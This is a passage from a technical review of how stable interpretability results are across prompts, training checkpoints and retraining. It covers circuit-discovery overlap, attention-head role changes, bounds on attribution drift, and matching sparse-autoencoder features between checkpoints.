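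Some of these circuits are also poor explanations. On subject-verb agreement, the Llama circuits disagreed with their models on at least 75% of prompts, so we can learn little from their instability about circuits that work. GPT-2 Small on IOI is a better test because its circuits had an error of just 0.11, but their bootstrap overlap was still only 0.67.

The choice of method can matter more than the data. On Greater-Than with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two variants of EAP-IG produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared three edges (an overlap of 0.086). The variants differed in how they combined scores and what they substituted for an edge's value. The two circuits had almost the same error, at 0.19 and 0.20.

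A low overlap can also be misleading. On IOI with Llama-3.2-1B, one method selected 7 edges and another selected 448, and the overlap was 0.016. This equals 7/448, so the larger circuit contains every edge of the smaller one. The overlap is low only because the methods selected such different numbers of edges.

Méloux and colleagues obtained 330 circuits for GPT-2 Small on Greater-Than by varying many settings at once. Only 464 of the graph's 32,491 edges appeared in any of these circuits. A few edges were in almost every circuit, the most common in 92% of them, while about half of the 464 were in fewer than 10%. The instability is therefore concentrated in a small part of the graph.

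### Scoring the edges more accurately

Better scores might make the circuits more stable. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's value by the average gradient along the way, which gives the wrong answer if the value changes fastest where the output is least sensitive to it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose conductance-based EAP (CEAP), which multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step. Let a_k be the edge's value at step k of K, and g_k the gradient there:

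EAP-IG score = (a_K − a_0) × (g_0 + … + g_(K−1)) / K

CEAP score = g_0 (a_1 − a_0) + … + g_(K−1) (a_K − a_(K−1))

Wu and colleagues give an example in which the output is the sum of two branches and the input changes from 0 to 3. The table shows the first branch.

| Input | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the branch's value | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| Gradient of the output | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 on average |
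| Change in the output | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The branch changes the output by 2/3, which is its CEAP score. Its EAP-IG score is 5/3 × 2/3, or 10/9, because the method spreads the large middle change over the whole path. The second branch's value rises evenly by 3 with a constant gradient of 1/3, so it changes the output by 1 and both methods score it 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first branch higher although the second has the larger effect. (The paper gives the EAP-IG scores as 10/3 and 3. Both are three times too large, but their order is right.)

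Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks branches by their true effect when the output is a sum of separate branches. A language model only partly fits this description. Each layer adds its result to a running total, but later layers process that total nonlinearly.

To test CEAP under resampling, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the circuits from each pair of sets. Across four GPT-2 and Pythia models and the same three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much. The theorem doesn't explain this gain, because it concerns the order of the scores, not how much they vary between samples. A method could rank the same two edges in the wrong order in every sample. CEAP's circuits also weren't consistently more faithful to the model, and CEAP still selects edges with a cutoff.

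### Different sentences, different circuits

Averaging over prompts assumes that the model handles them all in roughly the same way. Wu and colleagues tested this by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts generated from several sentence templates. For GPT-2 Small on subject-verb agreement, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. The circuits also depended on the template in the other two tasks and in Pythia-160M.

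The templates place the subject at different distances from the verb. In "The teachers the parent", the last word determines whether the next verb should be singular or plural. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the second word does, so the model has to carry that information across the sentence. It is not surprising that the model uses different edges for the two templates, even though a linguist would call both examples subject-verb agreement.

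Wu and colleagues also applied the circuit from the second sentence to the first. The two circuits had 712 and 754 edges and an overlap of 0.126. On the first sentence, the full model favoured the correct verb form by 0.12 in probability, the sentence's own circuit favoured it by 0.07, and the second sentence's circuit gave −0.22. Wu and colleagues conclude that the second sentence's circuit pushed the model in the opposite of the intended direction. The result shows that the circuit failed to transfer, but it doesn't establish that the circuit had the opposite effect. Every edge outside a circuit carries its value from the corrupted prompt, which calls for the other verb form, so a circuit that did nothing could also produce a negative number.

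Wu and colleagues found that training small code-writing models to use few non-zero parameters did not make them handle different templates more uniformly. Such training makes a model's circuits smaller, which might have forced it to handle every template in the same way. On a task about closing quotation marks, the overlap between templates was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in the ordinary model closest to it in performance.

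### Unstable estimates or several circuits?

These results could mean that each task has one circuit, but noisy estimates prevent us from finding it reliably. The approximation is probably not the only source of variation, because the exact scores also vary a lot between prompts. Alternatively, the model may have several circuits for what people regard as one task. Wu and colleagues report that circuits for different prompts in the same template are usually very similar, and it's hard to see why pure noise would give similar circuits within a template and nearly disjoint ones between groups.

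Both can be true, and the second can cause the first. Suppose half of all prompts follow template A and half follow template B. The edges of A's circuit score 1 on A's prompts and 0 on B's, and the edges of B's circuit do the reverse. Every edge then has a true average of 0.5, so the two circuits tie exactly. In a random sample of 100 prompts, the share from template A typically differs from one half by about 5 percentage points. If the selection rule has room for only one of the circuits, it will select A's circuit for some samples and B's for others. Scoring each edge perfectly on each prompt wouldn't prevent this, but analysing each template separately would.

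The bootstrap overlaps for Llama-3.2-1B on IOI averaged 0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.33, so some pairs of circuits must have been far more alike than others. Switching between a few alternative circuits would produce such a spread. However, Méloux and colleagues point out that a few borderline edges could also produce an uneven pattern, and these circuits are small enough for that to matter.

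It also helps explain why paraphrasing had so little effect in their study. They compared averages over whole datasets, which can stay much the same even if individual prompts use different edges. They also didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts, where Wu and colleagues found the sharpest division.

The number of alternatives may grow during training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined ten checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2-1B and measured how much the model reuses the same components across examples of a task. On five tasks, reuse was between 44% and 67% during the first 32 billion words or word pieces of training. Later in the main phase of training, it settled at 19% to 26% on IOI and lower on the other tasks. If a task's examples share fewer components at later checkpoints, a single averaged circuit also describes them less well.

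### When heads change jobs

Tigges and colleagues were the first to trace circuits across the training of language models of this kind. They applied EAP-IG to the 154 checkpoints of each of several Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The nodes in these circuits included attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones.

The heads didn't keep their roles during training. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying the correct name to the end of the sentence after about 4 billion tokens (words and word pieces) and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which helped continue sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", stopped doing so towards the end of training, just as a third head took over. The model's performance on the tasks hardly changed.

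To test whether the algorithm had also changed, Tigges and colleagues first worked out how the final model solves IOI. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this information to direct attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name or suppresses the repeated one. At each checkpoint, they identified the heads filling these roles and measured how much of the model's performance depended on them. Once the circuit had formed, the last group accounted for more than 70% of the relevant effect, and the figures for the other steps were generally above 50%. None of the measures shifted dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

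Tigges and colleagues reassigned the roles at every checkpoint, so their result shows only that some heads always filled each role, and these may not have been the same heads throughout. The evidence also comes from one simple task, one family of models and a set of only 70 IOI prompts. They expect that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more ways to reach the answer.

In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the turnover more precisely. At each checkpoint, they ran Pythia-160M on one prompt but replaced some heads' outputs at the last word with the same heads' outputs on a second prompt with a different answer. The replacement succeeds if the model then prefers the second prompt's answer. They looked for the smallest set of heads for which it succeeds on more than a given share of 1,000 prompt pairs. They used the same pairs at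 every checkpoint, so resampling can't explain any differences between checkpoints.

In the run they followed most closely, the model's accuracy on IOI stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. Over the same period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. When they required a success rate of 90%, the smallest set of heads they found changed size twelve times and grew from one head to five.

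The best head's success rate is an optimal value that can't jump, so its fall from 93% to 29% reflects a real change in how the model divides the work. The twelve changes in the size of the smallest set don't necessarily mean twelve reorganisations, because that size can jump. Given this and what Tigges and colleagues found in the same kind of model, the model most likely kept the last step of the algorithm but spread it over more heads.

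Across all ten runs and four tasks, He and colleagues compared 161 pairs of successive checkpoints whose accuracy differed by less than two percentage points. In 106 pairs, the size of the smallest set of heads changed for at least one of three required success rates. For nine of the runs they analysed only three checkpoints, 43,000 steps apart, so these figures don't show how often a small update changes the size. Some of the changes may not be real, because the larger sets came from a search that could have missed smaller ones. The change is certain in 33 cases, where they had tested every head and a single head was enough at only one of the two checkpoints.

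The ten runs differ only in their random seed, so they also allow a comparison between retrained models. All ended with at least 91% accuracy on IOI. One head was enough in two runs, four runs needed two heads, three runs needed three heads, and the smallest set found in the last run had five. The differences between finished runs are therefore about as large as those within the one run studied closely.

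A head can drop out of a circuit during training whether its score starts near the cutoff or far above it. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) studied induction heads in three models with about a billion parameters. These heads help a model continue a pattern it has already seen. The paper counted a head as part of the circuit if its selectivity, a measure of how specifically it responds to repeated patterns, was above 50. Some heads were near this cutoff and crossed it during training. But in one model, the two strongest heads fell from above 150 to 3 or less, so they would have dropped out under any reasonable cutoff. The circuit at formation overlapped the final one by only about a third.

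### Edges and nodes during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is closer to what an auditor faces when comparing two releases. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of arithmetic problem. They extracted a circuit at the start and at each of ten checkpoints, keeping the top 5% of edges. From one checkpoint to the next, the share of edges that changed was two to three times the share of nodes that did. Both shares fell as training went on.

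Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works mainly by rewiring edges. But nodes would change less than edges even if the edges changed at random, because a node stays in the circuit as long as it keeps one selected edge. A node with 20 selected edges could lose 19 of them and still count as unchanged. The ratio of edge change to node change would mean more if they had compared it with the same ratio for two circuits from one checkpoint on different prompts.

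The decline over time is more informative. If the selection changed only because of unrelated noise, we wouldn't expect the changes to become rarer as the model settled. The early changes also accompanied learning. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, for example, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 18% to about 78%. But a count of changed edges doesn't distinguish edges that were close to the cutoff from those whose scores changed a lot.

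### What an edge overlap can tell us

The same edge overlap can have very different causes. Wang and colleagues compared the 100 highest-scoring edges for addition and subtraction with those for multiplication and division, and found 51 in common, a Jaccard overlap of 0.34. Méloux and colleagues found an overlap of 0.33 between circuits for one task (Greater-Than) in one model (Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct) when only the prompts were resampled. The models and circuit sizes differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But an overlap of a third between two checkpoints could occur whether or not the model's computation has changed. To tell which, we also need to know the overlap between repeated analyses of each checkpoint.

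Differences in size further complicate the comparison. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found that the sets of neurons that Pythia models use for subject-verb agreement generally shrink during training. If a later set is half the size of an earlier one and lies entirely inside it, their Jaccard overlap is only 0.5. The study therefore divides the number of shared neurons by the size of the smaller set, which gives 1 here. The same measure would give 1 for the circuits of 7 and 448 edges.

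A coarser comparison is less sensitive to individual swaps. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares the top 1,000 edges of two models on identical prompts, then adds up the scores by component and by layer. When one head takes over from another in the same layer, the edges and components change, but the layer totals may not. But layer totals don't show whether the new head does the same job as the old one. Finding that out requires testing what each head does, as Tigges and colleagues did, which is possible only when someone already understands the algorithm.

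Another option is to run the edge set from one checkpoint inside the other. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) did this for anchoring, the tendency of a number in the prompt to pull the model's answer towards it. Circuits with 5% of the edges often transferred well between prompts with low and high anchors, but less reliably between variants of a model, which suggests that instruction tuning had changed which edges mattered most. A failed transfer is stronger evidence of a real change than a low overlap, because swapping two edges that contribute almost equally would lower the overlap but barely affect the circuit's performance. A successful transfer shows that the old edges can still perform the task in the new model, but if the new model has several circuits for the task, it may now rely mainly on others.

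## How do attributions change during fine-tuning and retraining?

A circuit can change because a different attention head starts performing the same function. Attributions to the input avoid this problem because the words of a sentence or the columns of a loan application are the same at every checkpoint, so researchers can compare the scores from two checkpoints directly. For one family of methods, they can also prove that similar outputs lead to similar scores, but this guarantee doesn't cover a list of the top few features. The changes researchers measure also depend heavily on how they compare the scores. In a study of three image models, two measures of similarity ranked the models in opposite orders.

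### How far can a score move?

Removal-based methods score a feature by removing it and measuring how the model's output changes. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves an upper bound on how much these scores can change when the model changes.

Most models need a value for every feature, so removing a feature means replacing its value. Write f(x_S) for the model's average output when the features in a set S keep their values and replacements fill in the rest. The replacements can come from three sources:

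- **Baseline:** fixed values, such as zeros.
- **Marginal:** values drawn from the data without regard to the features that remain.
- **Conditional:** values drawn from the data that fit the features that remain.

The method then combines these outputs into scores. The Shapley value, on which SHAP is based, averages the effect of adding feature i to different sets of other features:

φ_i = Σ w_S [f(x_S with i added) − f(x_S)],

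where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and the positive weights w_S add up to 1.

Let ε be the largest difference between the outputs of two models on any input. Averaging can't enlarge a difference, so f(x_S) also differs by at most ε between the models. Each bracket contains two such terms and therefore differs by at most 2ε. Since the weights add up to 1, no score moves by more than 2ε. For all d features together, this gives

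‖φ(f, x) − φ(f′, x)‖ ≤ 2√d × ε.

The same bound holds for leave-one-out scores, which remove one feature from the full input, and for Banzhaf values, which weight all sets of features equally. If an update changes no predicted probability by more than 0.01, no Shapley score can change by more than 0.02. With 100 features, the Euclidean length of the change in the vector of scores is at most 0.2.

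However, ε also covers inputs that people don't normally test. Baseline and marginal replacements can produce impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. If two checkpoints agree on every real application but differ on these, their attribution scores can still differ. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that exploited this to hide a model's reliance on sensitive features from LIME and SHAP.

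With conditional replacements, only the outputs on realistic inputs matter, so models that agree on all of those inputs receive the same scores. However, conditional replacements are harder to estimate and can make the scores more sensitive to changes in the input. An auditor also can't determine ε from a test set, because inputs outside the test set may produce larger differences.

Similar outputs don't guarantee similar gradients. Adding 0.001 × sin(1000x) to a model changes its output by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 1. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a line from a baseline x₀ to the input x. For this method, *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound based on the change in parameters rather than outputs. If K is the maximum rate at which the gradient changes with the parameters, the scores from models with parameters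 θ and θ′ differ by at most K × ‖x − x₀‖ × ‖θ − θ′‖. As with the earlier bound based on L, a valid K for a large network is likely to be too big for the bound to be useful.

### From scores to a list

Limiting how much attribution scores can change in an update doesn't prevent a ranking based on them from changing. For example, a model might be 0.30x₁ + 0.29x₂ before an update and 0.29x₁ + 0.30x₂ afterwards. With an input of x₁ = x₂ = 1 and a baseline of zero, each feature's score changes by only 0.01, but the two features swap places in the ranking.

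The Shapley scores of x₁ and x₂ change from 0.30 and 0.29 to 0.29 and 0.30, while the output at this input stays at 0.59. The models' outputs differ by at most 0.01 on the four inputs that the method needs, so by the bound, each score can move by at most 0.02. Each moves by 0.01, which is enough to make x₂ the most important feature instead of x₁.

We can still get a guarantee for the list by combining the bound with the half-gap rule. Since no score moves by more than 2ε, the top k features stay the same whenever 2ε is less than half the gap g, or

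ε < g/4.

In the example, the gap is 0.01, so the condition requires the outputs to agree to within 0.0025. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and many lists will stay the same after larger updates.

### Scores at consecutive checkpoints

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, measured how attributions changed while two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, learned to classify text. One task was to judge whether a film review was positive, and the other was to decide whether a sentence contained the answer to a question. Each run lasted five epochs, or passes through the training data, and Dhayalkar repeated it with three seeds. After every epoch, Dhayalkar explained the same 500 validation examples:

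1. Score each token by gradient × input, which multiplies the token's vector by the gradient of the output for the correct label.
2. Take the absolute values and scale them to add up to 1.
3. Compare each example's scores with those from the previous epoch using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it has reversed.

The drift for an epoch is 1 minus this correlation, averaged over the 500 examples. Drift fell early in training and then stayed low. Accuracy at epoch 3 was already within 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points of its peak.

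Dhayalkar also defines a stabilization point, the first epoch at which the average of that epoch's drift and the next one's is no higher than the median drift of the run. It was epoch 3 in every run, but this is not very informative. Each run had five epochs and so four drift values, for epochs 2 to 5. If these fall steadily, their median is the average of the values for epochs 3 and 4, so epoch 3 is always the first to qualify. A run with drifts of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 would also "stabilize" at epoch 3, although the order of the words would still be changing greatly.

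The fall in drift is more informative, but it could have occurred either because the words the model relies on stabilized or because later epochs changed the whole model less. Comparing the drift with the change in the model's outputs would help to distinguish these two causes.

Sengupta and colleagues studied a longer process, the training of a network that forecasts electricity demand. They averaged the attributions over many inputs and computed the cosine similarity between the averages at consecutive checkpoints. They don't name the attribution method in their description of this experiment. Over ten runs with different seeds, the mean similarity was between 0.80 and 0.98 at most checkpoints. The similarity varied most between seeds around epochs 10 to 40 and much less after epoch 50.

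The paper describes these values as consistently high, but two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.98 still differ by 20% of that length, and at 0.80 they differ by 63%. The stable period after epoch 50 also matters little in practice, because validation loss was lowest between epochs 5 and 15 in all ten runs, and a developer would normally keep one of those earlier checkpoints.

Sengupta and colleagues suggest using similarity to choose among checkpoints with nearly equal loss. At the checkpoints they chose this way, similarity ranged from 0.81 to 0.95 and averaged 0.90. (The paper gives the average as 0.908, but its ten values average 0.897.) Since they chose these checkpoints partly for high similarity, the average doesn't describe a typical update.

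Their wider comparison is harder to interpret because the main table and the appendices describe its numbers differently. For integrated gradients, the values are 0.32 for a model that recognises physical activities from phone sensors, 0.68 for one that classifies brain recordings and 0.93 for one that forecasts electricity demand. The activity model's explanations would be the most stable of the three if these values measure drift, as the main table labels them, but the least stable if they are reliability scores, as the appendices treat them.

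The second reading, that the values are similarities, is more plausible because SHAP has a value of −0.29 for the activity model and a drift can't be negative. On that reading, random explanations for the same model scored 0.43, higher than integrated gradients. A similarity between checkpoints is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what an uninformative explanation would score.

### What averaging hides

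Averaging attributions before comparing them can hide a complete reversal. In this example, two inputs have two features each, and the brackets show the features' scores.

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Input 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Average | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

For each input, all the importance has moved from one feature to the other, so the cosine similarity is 0. The averages are identical, so their similarity is 1. The formal definition in Sengupta and colleagues' paper compares explanations of one input at a time and would detect the reversal, but the experiment with ten seeds averaged the explanations first.

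Dhayalkar compared each example before averaging, so opposite changes couldn't cancel, but a low average can still hide a few large changes. If the ranking of words by attribution reversed completely in 10 of the 500 examples and stayed the same in the other 490, the average drift would be only 0.04. Someone whose loan application was one of the 10 couldn't tell from that average that the explanation for their application had changed.

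Taking absolute values also hides changes of sign. If the word "sharp" counts towards a positive review at one checkpoint and equally strongly against it at the next, its absolute score stays the same and the measured drift is zero.

### What ranks and thresholds exaggerate

Some measures make trivial changes look large. Suppose a method gives five words the scores 0.700, 0.270, 0.011, 0.010 and 0.009. One update swaps the top two scores, and another swaps the third and fifth, which reverses the order of the bottom three words.

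| Measure of similarity | Top two swapped | Bottom three reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard overlap of the top word | 0 | 1 |
| Jaccard overlap of the top three words | 1 | 0.5 |

The first update moves 43% of the total score from one word to another, while the second changes no word's score by more than 0.002. Cosine similarity reflects this difference, but Spearman's correlation makes the second update look larger because it uses only the words' ranks. In a long text where most words hardly matter, changes in the order of those words could account for much of the drift that Dhayalkar measured. The overlap between top-k lists changes only when a word crosses the cutoff.

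Researchers often turn image attributions into sets of pixels before comparing them. Elangovan and Ting (2026) did this in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* with three networks that were pretrained on ordinary photographs and then trained to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They trained only the final part of each network for the first ten epochs, then all the layers for the next ten. They compared attributions from epochs 8 and 19 on the 2,430 test images that all three networks had classified correctly at both epochs.

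Elangovan and Ting made heat maps with two gradient methods. LayerCAM weights each location in an internal layer by the gradient at that location. Grad-CAM++ uses higher-order derivatives to compute one weight per channel in the layer. They scaled every map to run from 0 to 1, kept the pixels above 0.2, and computed the Jaccard overlap between the pixels kept at the two epochs. They also computed the ordinary correlation between the full maps.

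| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Correlation, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | 0.643 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.506 |

When stability is measured by overlap, InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that any claim that a model's explanations are stable should name the attribution method. Their correlations suggest that it should also name the measure, because under both methods, ranking the networks by correlation exactly reverses their ranking by overlap. ResNet50V2, for example, is last by overlap and first by correlation.

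One possible reason is that overlap depends on how much of the image the maps cover. The expected overlap is about 0.67 for two maps that each cover a random 80% of an image, but about 0.18 for two that each cover a random 30%. Broad maps can therefore overlap a lot even if their strongest areas differ. When a map spreads outwards from the same centre, its overlap with the old map falls, but the overall pattern remains similar. This may have happened with ResNet50V2, whose maps spread out more during fine-tuning than those of the other networks, according to the paper's entropy measure.

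A threshold can also cause an abrupt change. Suppose a map has one pixel at 1.00, 100 pixels at 0.60, 300 pixels at 0.21 and the rest at zero. An update raises the brightest pixel to 1.10 and leaves the others alone. Scaling the map back to a maximum of 1 lowers the 300 pixels from 0.21 to 0.19, just below the threshold. The overlap drops from 1 to 0.25, although the update changed only one pixel and the correlation between the full maps stays above 0.999.

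InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM is also less certain than it looks. Elangovan and Ting weighted rare classes more heavily, so tuberculosis, with 4% of the test images, received 53% of the weight. Tuberculosis contributes 0.083 to a lead of 0.078, so the other four classes together slightly favour DenseNet201. In the paper's paired comparison, the lead is only 0.019, an effect the paper classes as negligible.

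Individual images can differ far more than these averages. For one X-ray of a patient with COVID-19, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.95 under LayerCAM and 0.07 under Grad-CAM++. Sengupta and colleagues point out that one possible source of such differences is that Grad-CAM++ divides by a sum of derivatives that can be close to zero. When it is, a small change in the model can alter the map sharply.

We also shouldn't expect perfect overlap, because the networks changed. Training all the layers raised InceptionV3's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.767 to 0.965. Keeping only the correctly classified images ensures that the network gave the same answer at both epochs, but it may have reached that answer differently.

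### Retrained models that fall into groups

Attributions can also differ between models trained separately on the same data. *EvoXplain* (Bensmail, 2026) studied the Adult Income dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For each of five train-test splits, Bensmail trained a small neural network 200 times, changing only the random seed.

Bensmail averaged each network's SHAP scores over test cases near the decision boundary to get one explanation per network, then grouped the 200 explanations with k-means clustering. This produced two groups in all five divisions, although average accuracy was always about 85%. Judging by the reported entropy, the smaller group contained between about 34% and 41% of the networks, so neither type of explanation was rare.

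The groups differed most in how they treated capital gains. Bensmail applied one network from each group to the same person. Both predicted a probability of 0.500, but capital gains counted strongly against a high income in one explanation and only weakly in the other. Many datasets have the Rashomon property, so some difference in how equally accurate networks weight the features is expected. The new finding is that the explanations formed two groups instead of scattering evenly around one average.

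When retrained models fall into groups that rely on different features, their average attribution can describe a model that doesn't exist. Suppose 100 networks give two features weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another 100 give them weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.5 for each feature, which is wrong for every network. Bensmail calls this a "ghost explanation". Averaging over retrained models makes a ranking more stable, but here it would do so by hiding the split between the two groups, which is the most important fact about the models.

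However, two distinct groups may still be close together. Bensmail chose the number of groups using the silhouette score, which compares the distances within groups to the distances between them, so it can be high even if all the explanations are very similar. The paper's cosine similarities for the five divisions never fall below 0.90, and in one division they round to 1.000. The difference between the groups may therefore be clear in some divisions and tiny in others.

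Clustering can also split a gradual change into separate groups. Bensmail trained logistic regression models on the breast cancer data while varying C, a setting that controls how strongly training discourages large weights. Clustering again produced two groups, but colouring the explanations by C showed that they formed a continuous path, which the algorithm had cut in two. With C fixed, there was only one group, as there was for neural networks trained on the same data from different seeds.

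Bensmail explained only the finished networks, so these results show how often a new training run ends in each group, but not whether a single run ever moves from one group to the other, or how quickly.

### When is an abrupt change real?

Sometimes an explanation changes abruptly because the model does. The best-documented example is the formation of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measured how well language models use earlier text by testing how much better they predict the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this ability improved sharply during a short period early in training. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss curve showed a visible bump.

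Olsson and colleagues also intervened to test whether induction heads caused the improvement, since timing alone wouldn't prove it. Ordinary one-layer models can't form these heads, and they showed no sharp improvement. When the architecture was changed so that a single layer could form them, the improvement appeared. Removing the heads from small trained models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational.

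This change appeared in both the model's behaviour and direct measurements of the heads, neither of which depends on a selection rule, so it was real. It was abrupt only compared with the rest of training. It took place over billions of tokens and many small updates, so closely spaced checkpoints would show the scores rising gradually, whereas a swap between near-tied features would still happen in a single step.

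A good attribution method should respond to such a transition. In a text that repeats a name, for instance, the earlier occurrence should receive a higher attribution once the model has induction heads. Stable attributions are therefore not always desirable. Sengupta and colleagues note that an explanation that never changes gets a perfect score on their reliability index, although it reveals nothing about the model.

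Lin and colleagues tested for the opposite quality, sensitivity to the network's parameters, by gradually replacing a trained network's parameters with random values. Attributions that stay similar under this randomization provide little information about what the network learned. On wine quality data, removal-based attributions diverged from the originals faster than those from integrated gradients or gradient × input.

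A difference of ε in the outputs can move a removal-based score by at most 2ε, so if a score moves by 0.2, the outputs must differ by at least 0.1 on some input. For example, if Bensmail's SHAP scores are accurate, the two networks that agreed about one person must disagree about other inputs, though perhaps only about unrealistic combinations of features. A change in a top-k list or a gradient does not establish any minimum difference in the outputs.

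In a second set of runs, Dhayalkar deliberately created a real change by starting 80% of the training examples with an artificial token that matched the correct label. The validation examples had no such token. The models learned to use this shortcut, and on training examples that contained the token, its share of total attribution peaked around epoch 3.

Dhayalkar stresses that validation accuracy remained competitive, so accuracy alone might not have revealed the problem. At epoch 3, accuracy was 1.7 to 4.6 points lower than in the runs without the shortcut, but a developer with only one run would have had nothing to compare it with. The stabilization point would not have revealed the shortcut either, since it was epoch 3 in both cases. The shortcut was visible in the attribution to one token, which Dhayalkar knew to examine because it had been inserted for the experiment.

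## How can internal features be matched between checkpoints?

Unlike the words of a prompt, SAE features have no fixed identity across checkpoints, because each SAE learns its own. To find out how a feature changed during an update, researchers must first decide which feature at the new checkpoint, if any, corresponds to it.

### Why one set of activations has many dictionaries

An SAE's features together form its dictionary. Training searches for a dictionary that rebuilds the activations accurately while using few features at a time, and many dictionaries do this almost equally well. When training produces a different dictionary, every later explanation uses different features.

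Sometimes the data don't determine which dictionary is right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Suppose two perpendicular unit vectors, u and v, always occur together in equal amounts. A dictionary that lists u and v separately reconstructs u + v exactly, but so does a dictionary with the single feature (u + v)/√2, and so do many pairs of directions between u and v.

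Even when one dictionary fits the data best, training may not find it. The loss isn't convex, so it has many local minima, and the SAE's random starting values influence which one training reaches.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much an SAE's features depend on its starting values. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different starting values. They then paired the features using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder vectors, which detect the features, and once with the decoder vectors, which write them back into the activation. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least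 0.7.

Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. The similarities formed a high cluster and a low one, so a slightly different threshold would probably give a similar result. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap fell when the dictionary was larger or more features could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. It was lower between TopK SAEs than between ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty.

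Features without partners could still be interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test of accuracy. The other SAE had no such feature, and the algorithm paired this one with a feature for characters embedded in longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a complete list of the features that the model "truly" uses.

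The model's own coordinates are also partly arbitrary. Srinivas notes in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* that an invertible transformation can make a representation unintelligible without changing what the model does. For example, if one linear layer multiplies its output by an invertible matrix R and the next linear layer multiplies by R⁻¹, the directions in the activations between them change but the model's outputs stay the same. Neighbouring checkpoints largely avoid this problem because a small update usually changes the activations only slightly, but models trained separately do not. For such models, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fit an affine map (a matrix and an offset) from one model's activations to the other's and use it to transfer the weights of an SAE. However, an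 affine map could hide a real change. If an update swapped the roles of two directions, for example, the map could swap them back.

Researchers have four main ways to compare features across checkpoints, and each uses a different definition of "the same feature".

| Design | Two features are the same if they have | What a new checkpoint requires |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen SAE | The same place in the old dictionary | Running the old SAE |
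| Refitted SAEs | Similar directions | Training and matching a new SAE |
| Joint dictionary | The same place in a dictionary fitted to all the checkpoints | Fitting the joint dictionary again |
| Built-in concepts | The same name in a fixed library | A model trained with that library |

An invented case shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose a model has a feature u that is active on apologies in stories. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and on those requests the new activations contain the direction

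r = 0.6u + 0.8w,

where w is at right angles to u and no old feature points close to w.

### Keeping the old dictionary

The method that needs the least compute is to train one SAE on the old model and apply it unchanged to every later checkpoint, as Chopra did to track fine-tuning. This works only if the old features still describe the later checkpoints well.

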